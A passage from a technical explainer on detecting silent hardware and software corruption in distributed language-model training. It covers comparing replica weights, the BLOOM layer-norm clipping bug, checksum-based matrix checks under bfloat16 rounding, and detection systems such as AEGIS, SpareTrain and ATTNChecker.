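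Errors that these monitors miss can still matter. First, errors in queries and keys can do lasting harm while barely moving the loss, and the monitors are worst at catching them. Second, a GPU that makes harmless errors now is likely to get worse, as Zheng and colleagues observed at ByteDance, and finding it early would let the team replace it before it does serious damage.

For a month-long run on a few hundred GPUs, a NaN test, a gradient-norm alarm and the update-size test are probably sufficient, because such a run is unlikely to have any corruption and is small enough to repeat in part. On 10,000 GPUs the same monitors are still worth running, because they catch the worst errors and take 1% or less of the training time, but they will miss most incidents. They are also weak evidence that a checkpoint is clean, since most corrupted runs have a normal loss curve.

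Each worker should log its loss, gradient norm and largest update before the all-reduce, along with the step number and the GPU's serial number. Without those records, an engineer who sees a spike in a 10,000-GPU run knows only that one of the GPUs may be at fault.

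## Comparing the weights held by different workers

Data-parallel workers that hold the same slice of the model should have bitwise identical weights after every step, so a single differing bit means that something went wrong. Losses and gradient norms are only similar across healthy workers, so a monitor that compares them needs a tolerance.

Comparing weights works even if training is not deterministic. When the all-reduce adds gradients in a different order, the average changes slightly, but every worker still receives the same average. The optimizer then updates each weight separately, so the order of addition no longer matters. Gradient clipping can be an exception, because the norm is a sum over many values. If workers add these values in different orders, their scaling factors can differ in the last bit, which can make their weights differ too.

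### Corruption before and after the all-reduce

Suppose four workers hold a weight of 1 and compute gradients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for it. The all-reduce gives all of them the mean, 0.25. With simple gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, each worker lowers its weight to 0.975.

If a fault turns worker 3's gradient from 0.3 into 100.3 before the all-reduce, the mean becomes 25.25. All four workers apply that mean and end up with the same wrong weight, −1.525, so comparing their weights does not reveal the fault.

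If the fault instead occurs after the all-reduce and turns worker 3's average from 0.25 into 25.25, only worker 3's weight becomes −1.525. Comparing the workers' weights reveals the fault immediately. Without a comparison, worker 3 computes its next gradient from the wrong weight. If that gradient is −0.9 and the other three workers again get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the new mean is −0.05, and all four workers apply it.

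| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, after step 1 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Fault before the all-reduce, after step 1 | −1.525 | −1.525 | −1.525 | −1.525 |
| Fault after the all-reduce, after step 1 | 0.975 | 0.975 | −1.525 | 0.975 |
| Fault after the all-reduce, after step 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −1.52 | 0.98 |

Worker 3's weight is still 2.5 away from the others because the workers average their gradients but not their weights. Worker 3's bad gradient has also made the other three weights wrong. They are 0.98 at step 2, instead of the 0.95 they would have reached with the original four gradients.

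GPUs spend most of each step on the forward and backward passes, so most of their errors will occur before the all-reduce, where comparing weights can't detect them. The comparison can detect errors in clipping and the optimizer update, flipped bits in stored weights, and software bugs that make workers apply different updates.

An error during the all-reduce can affect all the workers or only some of them. In one common method, the workers form a ring, pass a running total around until it is complete, and then pass the finished result around so that everyone has a copy. An addition error spoils the result for all of them, while an error in passing on the finished result affects only the workers further along. If the result starts at the first of eight workers and changes on its way from the second to the third, six workers receive the wrong value. Such errors may be rare, since Lei and colleagues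 saw no corruption in communication at ByteDance, but they can leave a majority of workers agreeing on a wrong value.

Some programs save memory by splitting the optimizer state among the data-parallel workers, a scheme known as ZeRO stage 1. Each worker updates only its own share of the weights and sends the result to the others. If a worker miscalculates, every replica gets the same wrong weights, so the copies still match. Comparing them can therefore detect only errors that occur after the exchange.

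### Equal weights, different gradients

To detect errors before the all-reduce, a program has to look at each worker's own gradients. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much workers differ at that point. The "inconsistency" in the title refers to differences in these training signals, while the weights stay equal throughout.

The paper proposes three measures: the standard deviation of the workers' losses, the standard deviation of their gradient norms, and the average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients, which is 1 when all gradients point the same way. In the four-worker example, the standard deviation of the gradients rises from 0.11 to 43 when one worker's gradient changes from 0.3 to 100.3, which makes the fault obvious even though the workers' weights remain equal.

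Li and colleagues tested this with different random seeds rather than with faults. They fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on eight Ascend chips and changed only the seeds, which control the order of the data and other random choices. All workers shared a seed in the first setting, one worker had a different seed in the second, and every worker had its own in the third. The losses and gradient norms spread further apart as more workers had different seeds. This is largely to be expected when workers draw their examples differently, and it gives no estimate of how many corruptions the measures would catch. The paper is also unclear about how much an ordinary loss curve would hide, because its abstract describes the averaged curves as smooth while its results mention larger deviations in them.

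Li and colleagues call the overhead negligible, which is true for the losses and norms because each worker shares only one number. Cosine similarity needs the full gradients. In the exact method with the least overhead, each of the *N* workers scales its gradient to length 1, and an all-reduce sums the scaled gradients. If the sum has norm *S*, the average pairwise similarity is (*S*² − *N*) / (*N*(*N* − 1)). This avoids comparing every pair, but it adds a second all-reduce as large as the usual one for the gradients.

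### Why the copies do not come back together

*Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* (ICML 2026) studies errors that corrupt the all-reduce, so that workers apply different gradient averages. It shows mathematically and in experiments that these errors accumulate. The workers' weights gradually drift apart, and training slows down or fails to converge.

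Simple gradient descent is enough to see why. Let *g*(*t*) be the average that all workers should receive at step *t*, and *e*ᵢ(*t*) the error in worker *i*'s copy of it. With learning rate *η*, the gap between workers *i* and *j* after *T* steps is:

*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ = −*η* Σ*ₜ* (*e*ᵢ(*t*) − *e*ⱼ(*t*))

The average gradient *g*(*t*) cancels out when one worker's weights are subtracted from another's, so ordinary training does not change the gap between them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 0.01 on one worker at every step, the gap after 10,000 steps is 10 if the errors always have the same sign, and typically about 0.1 if the signs are random.

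Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pulls the copies together, but very slowly. The language model BLOOM trained with a peak learning rate of 0.00006 and a weight decay of 0.1. These settings shrink a gap between copies by 0.0006% per step, so halving it would take about 115,000 steps, roughly the length of the whole run.

With Adam, a worker's weights can drift further from the other workers' weights even after the fault has gone. A wrong gradient average enters the worker's *m* and *v*, and while these differ from the other workers' values, the worker computes a different update from the same gradient. Copying the correct weights to that worker is therefore not enough, because they would start to drift again at the next step.

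The ICML paper's remedy, PAFT, periodically re-synchronises the workers' weights while training continues. It does so more often when the weights have drifted further apart, which saves communication when errors are mild. In tests on GPT-2, Llama 2 and the image-recognition network ResNet, PAFT recovered from many aggregation errors while preserving efficiency.

Re-synchronisation makes the copies equal again, but it can't remove bad gradients that the drifting worker has already contributed to the average. It can also hide a defective GPU, because the program keeps correcting the mismatch. A team that uses it should log each correction, including which worker drifted and by how much.

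### How BLOOM's weights drifted apart

The best-known case of copies of the weights drifting apart came from a software bug, when the research collaboration BigScience trained BLOOM on a French supercomputer. According to BigScience's record of the run, *tr11 176B ML*, training began on 11 March 2022 on 384 GPUs, divided into eight sets of 48 that each held one replica of the model. Within a replica, 12 groups of four GPUs held successive layers, and the four GPUs in a group split the weight matrices between them.

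Each of the four GPUs kept its own full copy of the normalisation layers. These layers hold roughly 4 million of the 176 billion weights, so splitting them would have saved little memory. The copies should have stayed identical.

The program clipped gradients to a norm of 1 using DeepSpeed's BF16Optimizer, which developers wrote at the last moment, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. Clipping first computes the norm, then scales the gradients down. The norm should count the normalisation weights only once, so the program has to skip three of the four copies, but the scaling has to include all four. Jiang and colleagues explain that the optimizer skipped the extra copies in the scaling too, so only the first GPU in each group clipped its normalisation gradients.

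If the norm was 2, for example, clipping should have halved every gradient, but a normalisation gradient of 0.04 became 0.02 on the first GPU and stayed at 0.04 on the other three. The bug had no effect in steps where the norm was below 1. At step 85,376, on 28 June, the logged norm was 0.132, so clipping would have changed nothing, but a gap between the GPUs' weights that had opened earlier would not have closed by itself.

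The loss looked normal, probably because training adjusted each GPU's slice of the matrices to that GPU's own normalisation weights. In effect, the run was training a slightly different model with four sets of normalisation weights. This becomes a problem when someone has to merge the four copies into one, either to use the finished model or to continue training on a different number of GPUs. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model on eight workers. After 2,000 steps, merging changed the loss by 1.1% on the validation data and 2.7% on the test data. After 4,000 steps, the differences were 3.1% and 4.7%.

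Comparing the eight replicas would not have revealed the bug. GPUs in the same position made the same mistake in every replica, so their weights should still have matched. The comparison has to include the copies of the unsplit weights inside each replica, as TrainCheck's equality rule does. Only one of the four GPUs in each group clipped correctly, so if the other three copies matched one another, a majority vote would have rejected the correct one.

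The developers found the drift after about 10 days, while investigating another error. Accounts of the repair time differ. Slides by Jiang and colleagues give four more days to diagnose and fix the bug. Their paper gives nine more days to merge the weights and limit the damage, and elsewhere 12 days to diagnose and resolve the problem. BigScience's code supports the four-day figure, since its developers discussed a workaround on 24 and 25 March, 13 and 14 days after the run began. The longer figures may include later work on merging the copies.

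*Sync layer norm* (thomasw21, 2022) introduced a workaround in which the four GPUs averaged their normalisation weights at each forward pass and used the average. This was a temporary measure until the team could repair the float32 master copies, from which the program rebuilds the bfloat16 weights after every update. The first version crashed in a test when it resumed from a checkpoint. Its all-reduce also mistakenly wrote the sum back into the stored weights. Four copies of 1 would give the correct average of 1 at the first pass but leave 4 in storage, so the next pass would use 4. The developers fixed this by copying the weights before summing them. The lasting repair was in DeepSpeed, whose list of changes includes the entry "Also clip all tp rank parameters", where "tp rank" means a worker in a tensor-parallel group.

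Averaging made sense for BLOOM because each of the four copies had trained with a different slice of the matrices, and no single copy suited all four slices. BigScience averaged them again when it moved the run to half as many machines in July 2022, and expected this to change the loss only slightly. After a hardware fault on one worker, averaging is the wrong repair because it spreads the error to the other workers. In the four-worker example, it would replace 0.98, 0.98, −1.52 and 0.98 with 0.355 on every worker, and if one copy held a NaN, all of them would become NaN.

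### A procedure for comparing copies

Sending every weight to every other worker would be slow, so each worker should send only a fingerprint. The whole check has six steps:

1. List the values that should be equal. These include the weights of data-parallel workers in the same position, the unsplit weights inside each replica, the optimizer state if each worker keeps a full copy, and settings such as the step counter and Adam's *β* factors.
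2. Compute a fingerprint for each tensor on its own GPU, from the float32 master copy. The bfloat16 weights can hide early drift, because they round small differences away.
3. Gather the fingerprints, which takes a few bytes per tensor.
4. If they differ, group the workers by fingerprint and look at the pattern before repairing anything.
5. Save both versions of the tensor that differs, with the step number and the GPUs' serial numbers.
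6. Copy the correct weights, optimizer state and settings to the worker that is wrong.

The pattern in step 4 often indicates the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One worker differs from all the others | Fault on that worker's GPU | Remove the GPU, then copy from the majority |
| The same position differs in every replica | Software bug | Stop and find the bug before choosing a copy |
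| Several workers share one wrong value | Error in passing on the all-reduce result, or a bug | Compare with earlier saved weights, because the majority may be wrong |
| Most workers differ slightly from one another | Missing synchronisation, or clipping factors that vary | Check the software |

The fingerprint should depend on the position of each value as well as its bits, unlike OpGuard's XOR.

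In step 6, the team has to trust the network to copy data correctly. Ma and colleagues made the same assumption when they overwrote a faulty machine's weights with a healthy machine's after every training step. They argue that copying uses no computing units and that the network has its own error-detecting and error-correcting codes.

Repairing one worker does not undo the fault's effect on the run, because that worker's bad gradients have affected the others since the first error. Comparing weights at every step limits the damage to about one step's update on one worker, but if the comparison runs only once a day, going back to a clean checkpoint may be safer.

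Comparing the averaged gradient before the optimizer uses it is also useful, as a later bug in DeepSpeed shows. When a program added up gradients over several groups of text before an update, the bfloat16 optimizer left the last group's gradient out of the average across workers. The test for this bug runs two workers and prints the norm of each one's accumulated gradient, and the two norms differ just before the optimizer step. If the workers then split the update between them, as in ZeRO stage 1, they exchange the results and end up with equal weights, so only the gradient comparison would reveal the bug.

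PyTorch and Megatron-LM cover only part of this procedure. PyTorch's standard tool for data-parallel training, DistributedDataParallel, copies the first worker's weights to the others at the start and then relies on every worker applying the same updates. Megatron-LM has an option that hashes each worker's weights at a chosen interval and stops the run if the data-parallel copies differ. This check does not compare unsplit weights inside a replica, so it would not have caught the BLOOM bug.

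### How often to compare

In BLOOM's layout, each GPU held about 14.7 GB of the float32 weights. The type of GPU that BigScience used can read its memory at about 2 TB per second, so a simple fingerprint of those weights needs roughly 7 milliseconds. A BLOOM step took about 105 seconds, so comparing fingerprints at every step would add less than 0.1% to the step time, even if fingerprinting were ten times slower.

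Megatron-LM computes its hashes on the CPU, which is far slower. At about 1 GB per second, the same weights would take 15 seconds, or 14% of a BLOOM step, so the team would have to compare less often. Suppose one comparison takes *c* seconds, the copies come apart once every *M* seconds on average, and the team then repeats all the work since the last comparison. If the comparisons are *T* seconds apart, the share of time lost is about:

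*c* / *T* + *T* / (2*M*)

The total time lost is smallest when *T* = √(2*cM*). If *c* is 15 seconds and the copies diverge once every eight days, *T* is about 76 minutes, or 43 BLOOM steps, and about 0.7% of the time is lost. With a fingerprint that takes 0.01 seconds, *T* falls to about two minutes, which for BLOOM means comparing at nearly every step. The eight-day figure is the average interval between AEGIS incidents of all kinds for 10,000 GPUs. Many of those incidents would not make the copies differ, so a real run could usually compare less often.

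However often the program compares the workers' weights, it should also compare them just before it saves a checkpoint. A checkpoint often stores only one copy of each weight, so it cannot be used later to check whether the copies agreed. Matching copies do not prove that a checkpoint is free of corruption, because an error before the all-reduce affects every copy equally.

### When there are only two replicas

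With two replicas, a mismatch proves that something is wrong, but there is no majority to show which copy is wrong. It still narrows the search from thousands of GPUs to the two that hold the differing copies. Weights that are not split across GPUs may have more copies. With two replicas and four GPUs sharing each matrix, every normalisation weight exists eight times, so a majority vote is possible.

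For the rest, the team can repeat the optimizer update. This needs only the old weights, the optimizer state and the averaged gradient, so a spare GPU can do it in a fraction of the time a training step takes and provide a third result. The program must keep the old values until the comparison is finished, which takes memory. If memory is short, it can compare a different part of the model at each step and save the old values only for that part.

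When only two copies of a weight are available and they differ, the size of the change can sometimes show which is wrong. Adam limits how far it moves a weight in one step, whatever the gradient. With BLOOM's settings, the limit is about 1.2 times the learning rate, or at most about 0.00007 per step, plus a very small change from weight decay. Over 100 steps, a weight can therefore move by at most about 0.007. If the copies matched 100 steps ago and one has since moved by 0.003 and the other by 2.5, the second is wrong.

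This test catches flipped bits in a stored weight and large errors in the update. It misses a wrong gradient that a working optimizer has processed, because Adam keeps the resulting update within the limit. Such a gradient is easier to find in the optimizer state. If *v* for one weight is thousands of times larger on one GPU than on the other, the GPU with the larger value probably received a corrupted gradient, though a fault that set the other GPU's *v* to zero would look similar.

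If neither copy is clearly wrong, it is safer to take both GPUs out for testing and restart from the last checkpoint at which the copies agreed. Averaging the copies or picking one at random could put the error into both replicas, and their fingerprints would match again.

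## Checking the arithmetic while training runs

Comparing weights reveals only errors that happen after the all-reduce, but GPUs do most of their arithmetic before it. Catching those earlier errors requires checking the calculations themselves. Repeating all of them on a second set of GPUs would double the cost of the run. Methods that need less computation test a result with an algebraic shortcut, or compare the results of calculations that the training program already does twice.

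### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which has a cheap test. Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, introduced it for arrays of small processors. Suppose a chip multiplies A by B to get C, and let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows, and the grouping in a product makes no difference, so:

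(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side sums each row of the finished product, C. The right side sums each row of B and multiplies A by those sums, so it does not use C.

If A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], their product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its rows add up to 41 and 93. The same totals can be found without the product. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

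The same trick works for columns. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, so the columns of the product should add up to 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. Now suppose a fault turns the 50 into 54:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 54 | 97 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 76 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

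Only row 2 and column 2 have the wrong sum, so the error is where they cross. Both sums are 4 too high, and subtracting 4 from that entry restores the correct value.

Row sums alone can also locate an error, as Gao, Hua and Chen explain in *V-ABFT* (2026). The program computes a second sum for each row, multiplying each entry by its column number. For row 2 this weighted sum is 43 + 2 × 54 = 151, while the route through B gives 143. The weighted sum is off by 8 and the plain sum by 4, so the error is in column 8 / 4 = 2.

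This correction works only if the row contains a single error. In a longer row, errors of 4 in columns 1 and 3 would also give a ratio of 2, and the program would change a correct value in column 2. On the faulty matrix unit that engineers traced at ByteDance, the wrong values mostly came in groups of four, so repeating the calculation is safer than relying on the correction.

The check needs far less arithmetic than the multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications and as many additions. The row check takes about 50 million steps, or 0.07% as many. The measured overhead is higher, partly because adding up rows cannot use the GPU's matrix units, which are much faster than its other circuits.

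The check misses errors that cancel out, though this would rarely happen. For example, if a fault changed the product to [[23, 18], [39, 54]], all four values would be wrong but every row and column sum would still be right. A more practical limit is that the check tests only the multiplication. If a value in A was already wrong when the multiplication began, both calculations would use it and their results would match.

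### Why rounding hides real faults

Because of rounding, the two calculations seldom give exactly the same result, even on a healthy chip, so the program has to allow for a small difference. Huang and Abraham warned that large rounding errors could cause false alarms, but left the analysis to others.

The classical allowance for rounding error is *K*, the number of products the chip adds up for each output value, multiplied by the format's relative precision *u*. The mathematics behind it holds only if *Ku* is at most 0.01, according to Khosla's *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026). For *K* = 4,096, *Ku* is about 0.0005 in float32 but 32 in bfloat16, so the formula gives no usable limit for the format that most training runs use. When Ma and colleagues tried the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines. They switched to float32, and the check then missed 14 of their 15 faulty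 machines. They suggest that most real errors were small enough to pass as rounding, although some machines may also have made no errors during the test.

Rounding in bfloat16 can hide a fault from a row-sum check. Suppose a row of the product contains 4,096 positive and negative values with magnitudes around 300. Bfloat16 can store only even numbers in this range, so rounding changes each value by up to 1. These errors partly cancel, but they typically add up to about 37. A fault that changes one value by 30 would therefore not stand out in the row sum. In float32, the rounding errors would add up to well under 1, so an error of 30 would be obvious.

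Engineers can still measure the usual gap and set the threshold from that. Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications of random bfloat16 matrices on one GPU, collected about 80 million row gaps, and used the largest of these to estimate a threshold that should raise one false alarm in a million multiplications. Khosla then flipped bits in finished matrix products. The check caught 304 of 400 flips in the exponent, 155 of 200 flips of the sign, and none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest three fraction bits.

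Even if only one check in a million raised a false alarm, a run on 10,000 GPUs that each checked 500 multiplications per step would have about five false alarms in every step. A tighter threshold would catch smaller faults but cause even more false alarms.

Gao and colleagues instead calculate a separate threshold for each row from the largest, smallest and average values in the two matrices. These thresholds raised no false alarms in their tests, but in bfloat16 they were 48 to 158 times larger than the actual rounding errors, compared with 7 to 20 times in float32.

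Whatever the threshold, the program needs a separate test for NaN and infinity. A greater-than comparison with NaN is always false, so a program that checks only whether the gap exceeds the threshold treats NaN as normal. Khosla's analysis code mishandled results that were not finite, and it understated the detection rate for some types of fault by up to 14 percentage points.

### Adding up the rows before the chip rounds

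AEGIS, the ByteDance system, avoids most of the rounding. The GPU's matrix unit keeps its running totals in float32 and rounds them to bfloat16 only when it writes out the result. Lei and colleagues wrote a kernel that sums each row from the float32 totals before this rounding.

They compared the two versions by adding errors of known size to single values. To choose the sizes, they first ran 500 fault-free training steps and recorded the median float32 gap for each operation. They then injected errors from a tenth of that gap to 100,000 times as large, repeating each setting 100 times.

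| Size of error, as a multiple of the normal float32 gap | Caught with bfloat16 sums | Caught with float32 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The bfloat16 check needed errors about 10,000 times larger to be as reliable as the float32 check. The 80% in the first row is surprising, because an error a tenth as large as ordinary rounding should be hard to notice. That figure is difficult to interpret without the number of false alarms at the same settings. But float32's advantage is too large to depend on the false alarms, and other evidence supports it. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking before the final rounding is about 1,000 times more sensitive than checking after it. In ByteDance's production runs, checksums of bfloat16 outputs never located a corruption, and every confirmed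 checksum detection used the float32 totals.

The approach should also work for training in 8-bit formats. Gao and colleagues point out that the chip still sums the products of 8-bit numbers in float32, so the precision of the inputs hardly affects the check. The main obstacle is that ordinary matrix libraries return only the rounded result, so a team has to modify the kernel.

### Confirming a suspicious result

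Even with float32 totals, a large gap only suggests a fault. AEGIS adjusts its threshold to the recent size of the gaps. When a gap exceeds the threshold, AEGIS repeats the calculation on the same inputs and reports a fault only if the two results differ in any bit. This requires deterministic kernels, but it prevents ordinary rounding from causing a false report.

Repeating a calculation immediately would delay training, so Lei and colleagues postpone the repeats. GPUs in a pipeline often wait for activations or gradients from other GPUs, and AEGIS repeats calculations during these gaps. It also reserves a short, fixed period at the end of each step for any remaining repeats. When a repeat confirms a fault, AEGIS reports the GPU and the operation, and the team can restart from an earlier checkpoint.

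The program may have deleted the inputs by the time a GPU is free, so AEGIS has to save what it will need for the recomputation. Saving whole matrices would take too much memory. In the forward pass, B usually holds weights, which stay in memory anyway. AEGIS therefore saves only the row of A with the largest gap and the matching row of the result. If A has 8,192 rows, recomputing this one row takes 1/8,192 of the original work.

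Weight gradients are harder to check because both matrices being multiplied, A and B, are temporary. AEGIS checks the row sums and column sums of these products, then saves the worst row of A, the worst column of B and the matching part of the result. The extra copying makes this version of the check slower.

This design can miss a defect that always produces the same wrong answer from the same inputs, because the repeat runs on the suspect GPU. The two results match, and AEGIS dismisses the alarm. Every fault that Lei and colleagues observed was intermittent, but that is partly to be expected, since their method can miss consistent ones. Zheng and colleagues tested a GPU that got one float64 multiplication wrong every time. AEGIS might still catch such a GPU if the saved row runs on a different part of the chip the second time, or if its gaps are large enough to trigger the separate outlier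 warning.

### A test for attention

Attention involves several matrix multiplications, and checking each one separately would add overhead. Lei and colleagues found a single test that covers many of them. It relies on the fact that softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1.

Call the table of weights P, the value vectors V and the output O, so that O = PV. In the backward pass, the kernel receives the gradient of the output, dO, and computes the gradient of the values:

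dV = Pᵀ dO

Here Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying both sides from the left by a row of ones, **1**ᵀ, adds up their columns:

**1**ᵀ dV = (**1**ᵀ Pᵀ) dO

The columns of Pᵀ are the rows of P, and each of them adds up to 1. The expression in brackets is therefore just a row of ones, which leaves:

**1**ᵀ dV = **1**ᵀ dO

Each column of dV must have the same sum as the matching column of dO. Suppose there are two tokens, the rows of P are (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and one column of dO contains 2 and 4. The matching column of dV contains 1 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3 and 0 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3. Both columns add up to 6. If a fault turned the weight 0.75 into 0.5, the second value of dV would be 2 and the column would add up to 5.

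The test requires only two sets of column sums, but it detects errors in the attention scores as well as in the last multiplication. FlashAttention does not store the attention weights P. It recomputes the scores in the backward pass and converts them to weights using totals saved in the forward pass. If the scores were wrong in either pass, the recomputed scores no longer match the saved totals, so the weights stop adding up to 1 and the column sums differ.

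The test does not cover the output of the forward pass or the gradients for queries and keys. It also passes whenever the attention weights are wrong but still add up to 1. For example, if a query is already wrong when it reaches the attention kernel, both passes use it, so the column sums agree even though the model attends to the wrong tokens.

### Comparing results that the program computes twice

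If training is deterministic, a healthy GPU that recomputes activations in the backward pass must get exactly the same bits as in the forward pass. AEGIS takes an XOR fingerprint of the output each time and compares the two fingerprints, so it detects errors without running the layers an extra time.

This check needs no threshold because there is no rounding to allow for. It also works for any operation in the recomputed layers, including normalisation and activation functions, which checksums do not cover. FlashAttention itself recomputes the attention scores, and AEGIS compares fingerprints of those too.

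AEGIS fingerprints only the last output in each recomputed stretch. Lei and colleagues argue that an error in an earlier operation will always change this output. Most do, but a small error can disappear when a later operation rounds its result, and the wrong intermediate value could still enter the gradients. Since such an error has to be small, checking only the last output is probably a reasonable saving.

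Fingerprints cannot check the gradient calculations, because the program does those only once. They also cover less when a team has enough memory to keep its activations. Checksums matter more in those cases.

| Part of the training step | AEGIS check |
|---|---|
| Recomputed layers, including normalisation | Fingerprints |
| Matrix products in the forward pass, and gradients for activations | Row checksums |
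| Gradients for weights | Row and column checksums |
| Attention scores and softmax | Fingerprints and the test of column sums |
| Separate element-by-element operations | None |

The optimizer update is an element-by-element calculation, so comparing the workers' weights is a useful addition to these checks.

### What AEGIS caught in production

Fingerprints found 12 of the 18 incidents in ByteDance's deployment, while checksums and outlier warnings found the other six. Fingerprints cover more kinds of operation, and AEGIS applied the checksums to only a sample of the multiplications to save time, so these counts don't show that fingerprints are twice as good.

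The sampling keeps the overhead to 0.86%. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs with every multiplication checked, AEGIS added an average overhead of 1.6% with row checksums and 2.35% with row and column checksums. The highest overhead was 2.6%. Overhead rose roughly in proportion to the share of multiplications checked, so a team can choose how much overhead to accept.

Sampling delays detection of a recurring fault. If the program checks 10% of multiplications at random, it has a 95% chance of catching a faulty GPU within 29 detectable errors, and most of those errors will have reached the model. It would miss a fault that happens only once 90% of the time.

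Lei and colleagues also tested AEGIS on eight machines with known faults, running a training job ten times on each. The faults were in normalisation, matrix multiplication, attention and memory. AEGIS caught all eight, but no single check caught them all. The test somewhat favours AEGIS because at least two of the machines had first been found using it. Even without that bias, catching eight out of eight would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 70%.

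Outside this test, Lei and colleagues know of one defective GPU that AEGIS missed. Its fault affected operations outside the model's main layers, and the team says that covering them mainly requires a new check for each type of operation.

A software bug caused one alarm. The training framework had read invalid input data, which caused a kernel to write outside its own memory, so the recomputed activations no longer matched the originals. A confirmed mismatch is therefore good evidence that something is wrong but doesn't prove that the GPU is defective.

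### Running every calculation twice

Checksums and fingerprints leave some operations unchecked. The most thorough alternative is dual modular redundancy, which runs every operation twice and compares the results. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by using the recomputation in the backward pass as the second run, much as AEGIS does, and by repeating the remaining operations when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

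Suppose a program groups four operations, F1 to F4, and saves only the input of F1 and the output of F4. In the backward pass it recomputes F1, F2 and F3, because the gradients need their results. It doesn't recompute F4, because that output is still in memory. SpareTrain adds a second run of F4 and compares its output with the saved one. All four operations have then run twice, with only one run added for the check.

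Training doesn't normally run the gradient calculations twice, so SpareTrain has to add a second run. GPUs spend part of each training step waiting for data from other GPUs, and SpareTrain runs the repeats then. It measures a few steps in advance to find out how long each operation takes, how much memory is free and when the GPU is waiting. A planner then assigns each repeat to a waiting period. If there isn't enough memory to hold the inputs until then, the GPU repeats the shortest operations immediately. Mixture-of-experts models need some of this planning during the run, because the amount of work for each expert depends on the text.

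Park and colleagues tested SpareTrain with three models, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout, on up to 32 GPUs. Training with SpareTrain was 3% to 14% slower than unprotected training. In one set of runs, training processed 346 tokens per second without protection, 226 with simple duplication and 299 with SpareTrain. Simple duplication did not halve the speed because the GPUs were already idle part of the time.

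SpareTrain's overhead is several times that of AEGIS, but it also checks operations that AEGIS does not. Its overhead would probably be higher in a program that already overlaps communication with calculation, because there would be less idle time to use.

Park and colleagues justify the overhead partly by arguing that checksums are impractical at the low precision of language model training. AEGIS largely avoids this problem for matrix multiplication by using float32 totals, but not for other operations. The published tests of SpareTrain measure its speed. Its claim to full detection rests on the reasoning that duplicated computations will reveal errors, which assumes that a GPU will not make the same mistake twice. A defect that gives the same wrong answer every time would go undetected, as it can in AEGIS.

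### Correcting errors in attention

If a check finds an error before it spreads, the program may be able to repair it and continue. *ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for the six matrix multiplications in attention. It focuses on infinity, NaN and numbers near the largest the format can hold, because these are the most likely to stop a model from training. In the paper's experiments, a single NaN in the queries, keys or values always made the loss NaN.

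Such extreme values also break the usual method of locating an error. If the 50 in the earlier example became infinity, both the plain and the weighted sum of its row would be infinite, and dividing one by the other would give NaN instead of a column number. ATTNChecker therefore searches the row for the infinite value and recovers the correct one by subtracting the rest of the row from the expected sum (93 − 43 = 50).

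ATTNChecker has to correct errors quickly because they spread in attention. One wrong value in a query affects a single row of scores, but one wrong value in a key affects a whole column, because every token's query is compared with that key. Softmax is then applied to each row, and since every row now contains a bad score, the error spreads to the entire table and the checksums can no longer correct it. ATTNChecker divides attention into three sections and checks the result at the end of each. Within a section, it carries the checksums from one multiplication to the next instead of recomputing them. It can correct one original error per section.

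Liang and colleagues tested four models, including BERT and GPT-2, on a server with four GPUs. They injected errors at about 5,000 positions in each matrix, one at a time, and ATTNChecker corrected all of them. It added 7% to training time on average. They also report that recovery has up to 49 times less overhead than going back to a checkpoint, but this comparison assumes a checkpoint after every step, and large runs save much less often.

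ATTNChecker covers a narrow set of faults, because defects seldom produce infinity or NaN. It also needs the full table of attention scores, which FlashAttention never stores. Training continues after ATTNChecker corrects an error, so a defective GPU can stay in use unless the program records each correction and the GPU where it happened.

### Recomputing queries and keys

Errors in queries and keys can do lasting harm while barely changing the loss. Xia and colleagues therefore compute the queries and keys twice in every layer, including the multiplications that produce them, any normalisation, and the step that adds information about each token's position. The program compares the two results using two 64-bit fingerprints of each tensor, one of which depends on the position of every value. If either fingerprint differs between the two computations, the program discards the gradients and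 repeats the training step.

This check caught every fault that the team injected into the queries and keys. For the rest of the forward pass, their TrainSDC system relies on comparing the growth of activations across workers. The two checks together caught the following shares of 403 forward faults per setting:

| Wrong values per fault | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
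| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

Attention scores and the weights computed from them accounted for 29% of the missed faults. They are computed after the queries and keys, so the duplicate calculation does not include them. AEGIS's two attention checks cover this part, and a team could combine them with TrainSDC's duplicate calculation of the queries and keys.

### How the methods compare

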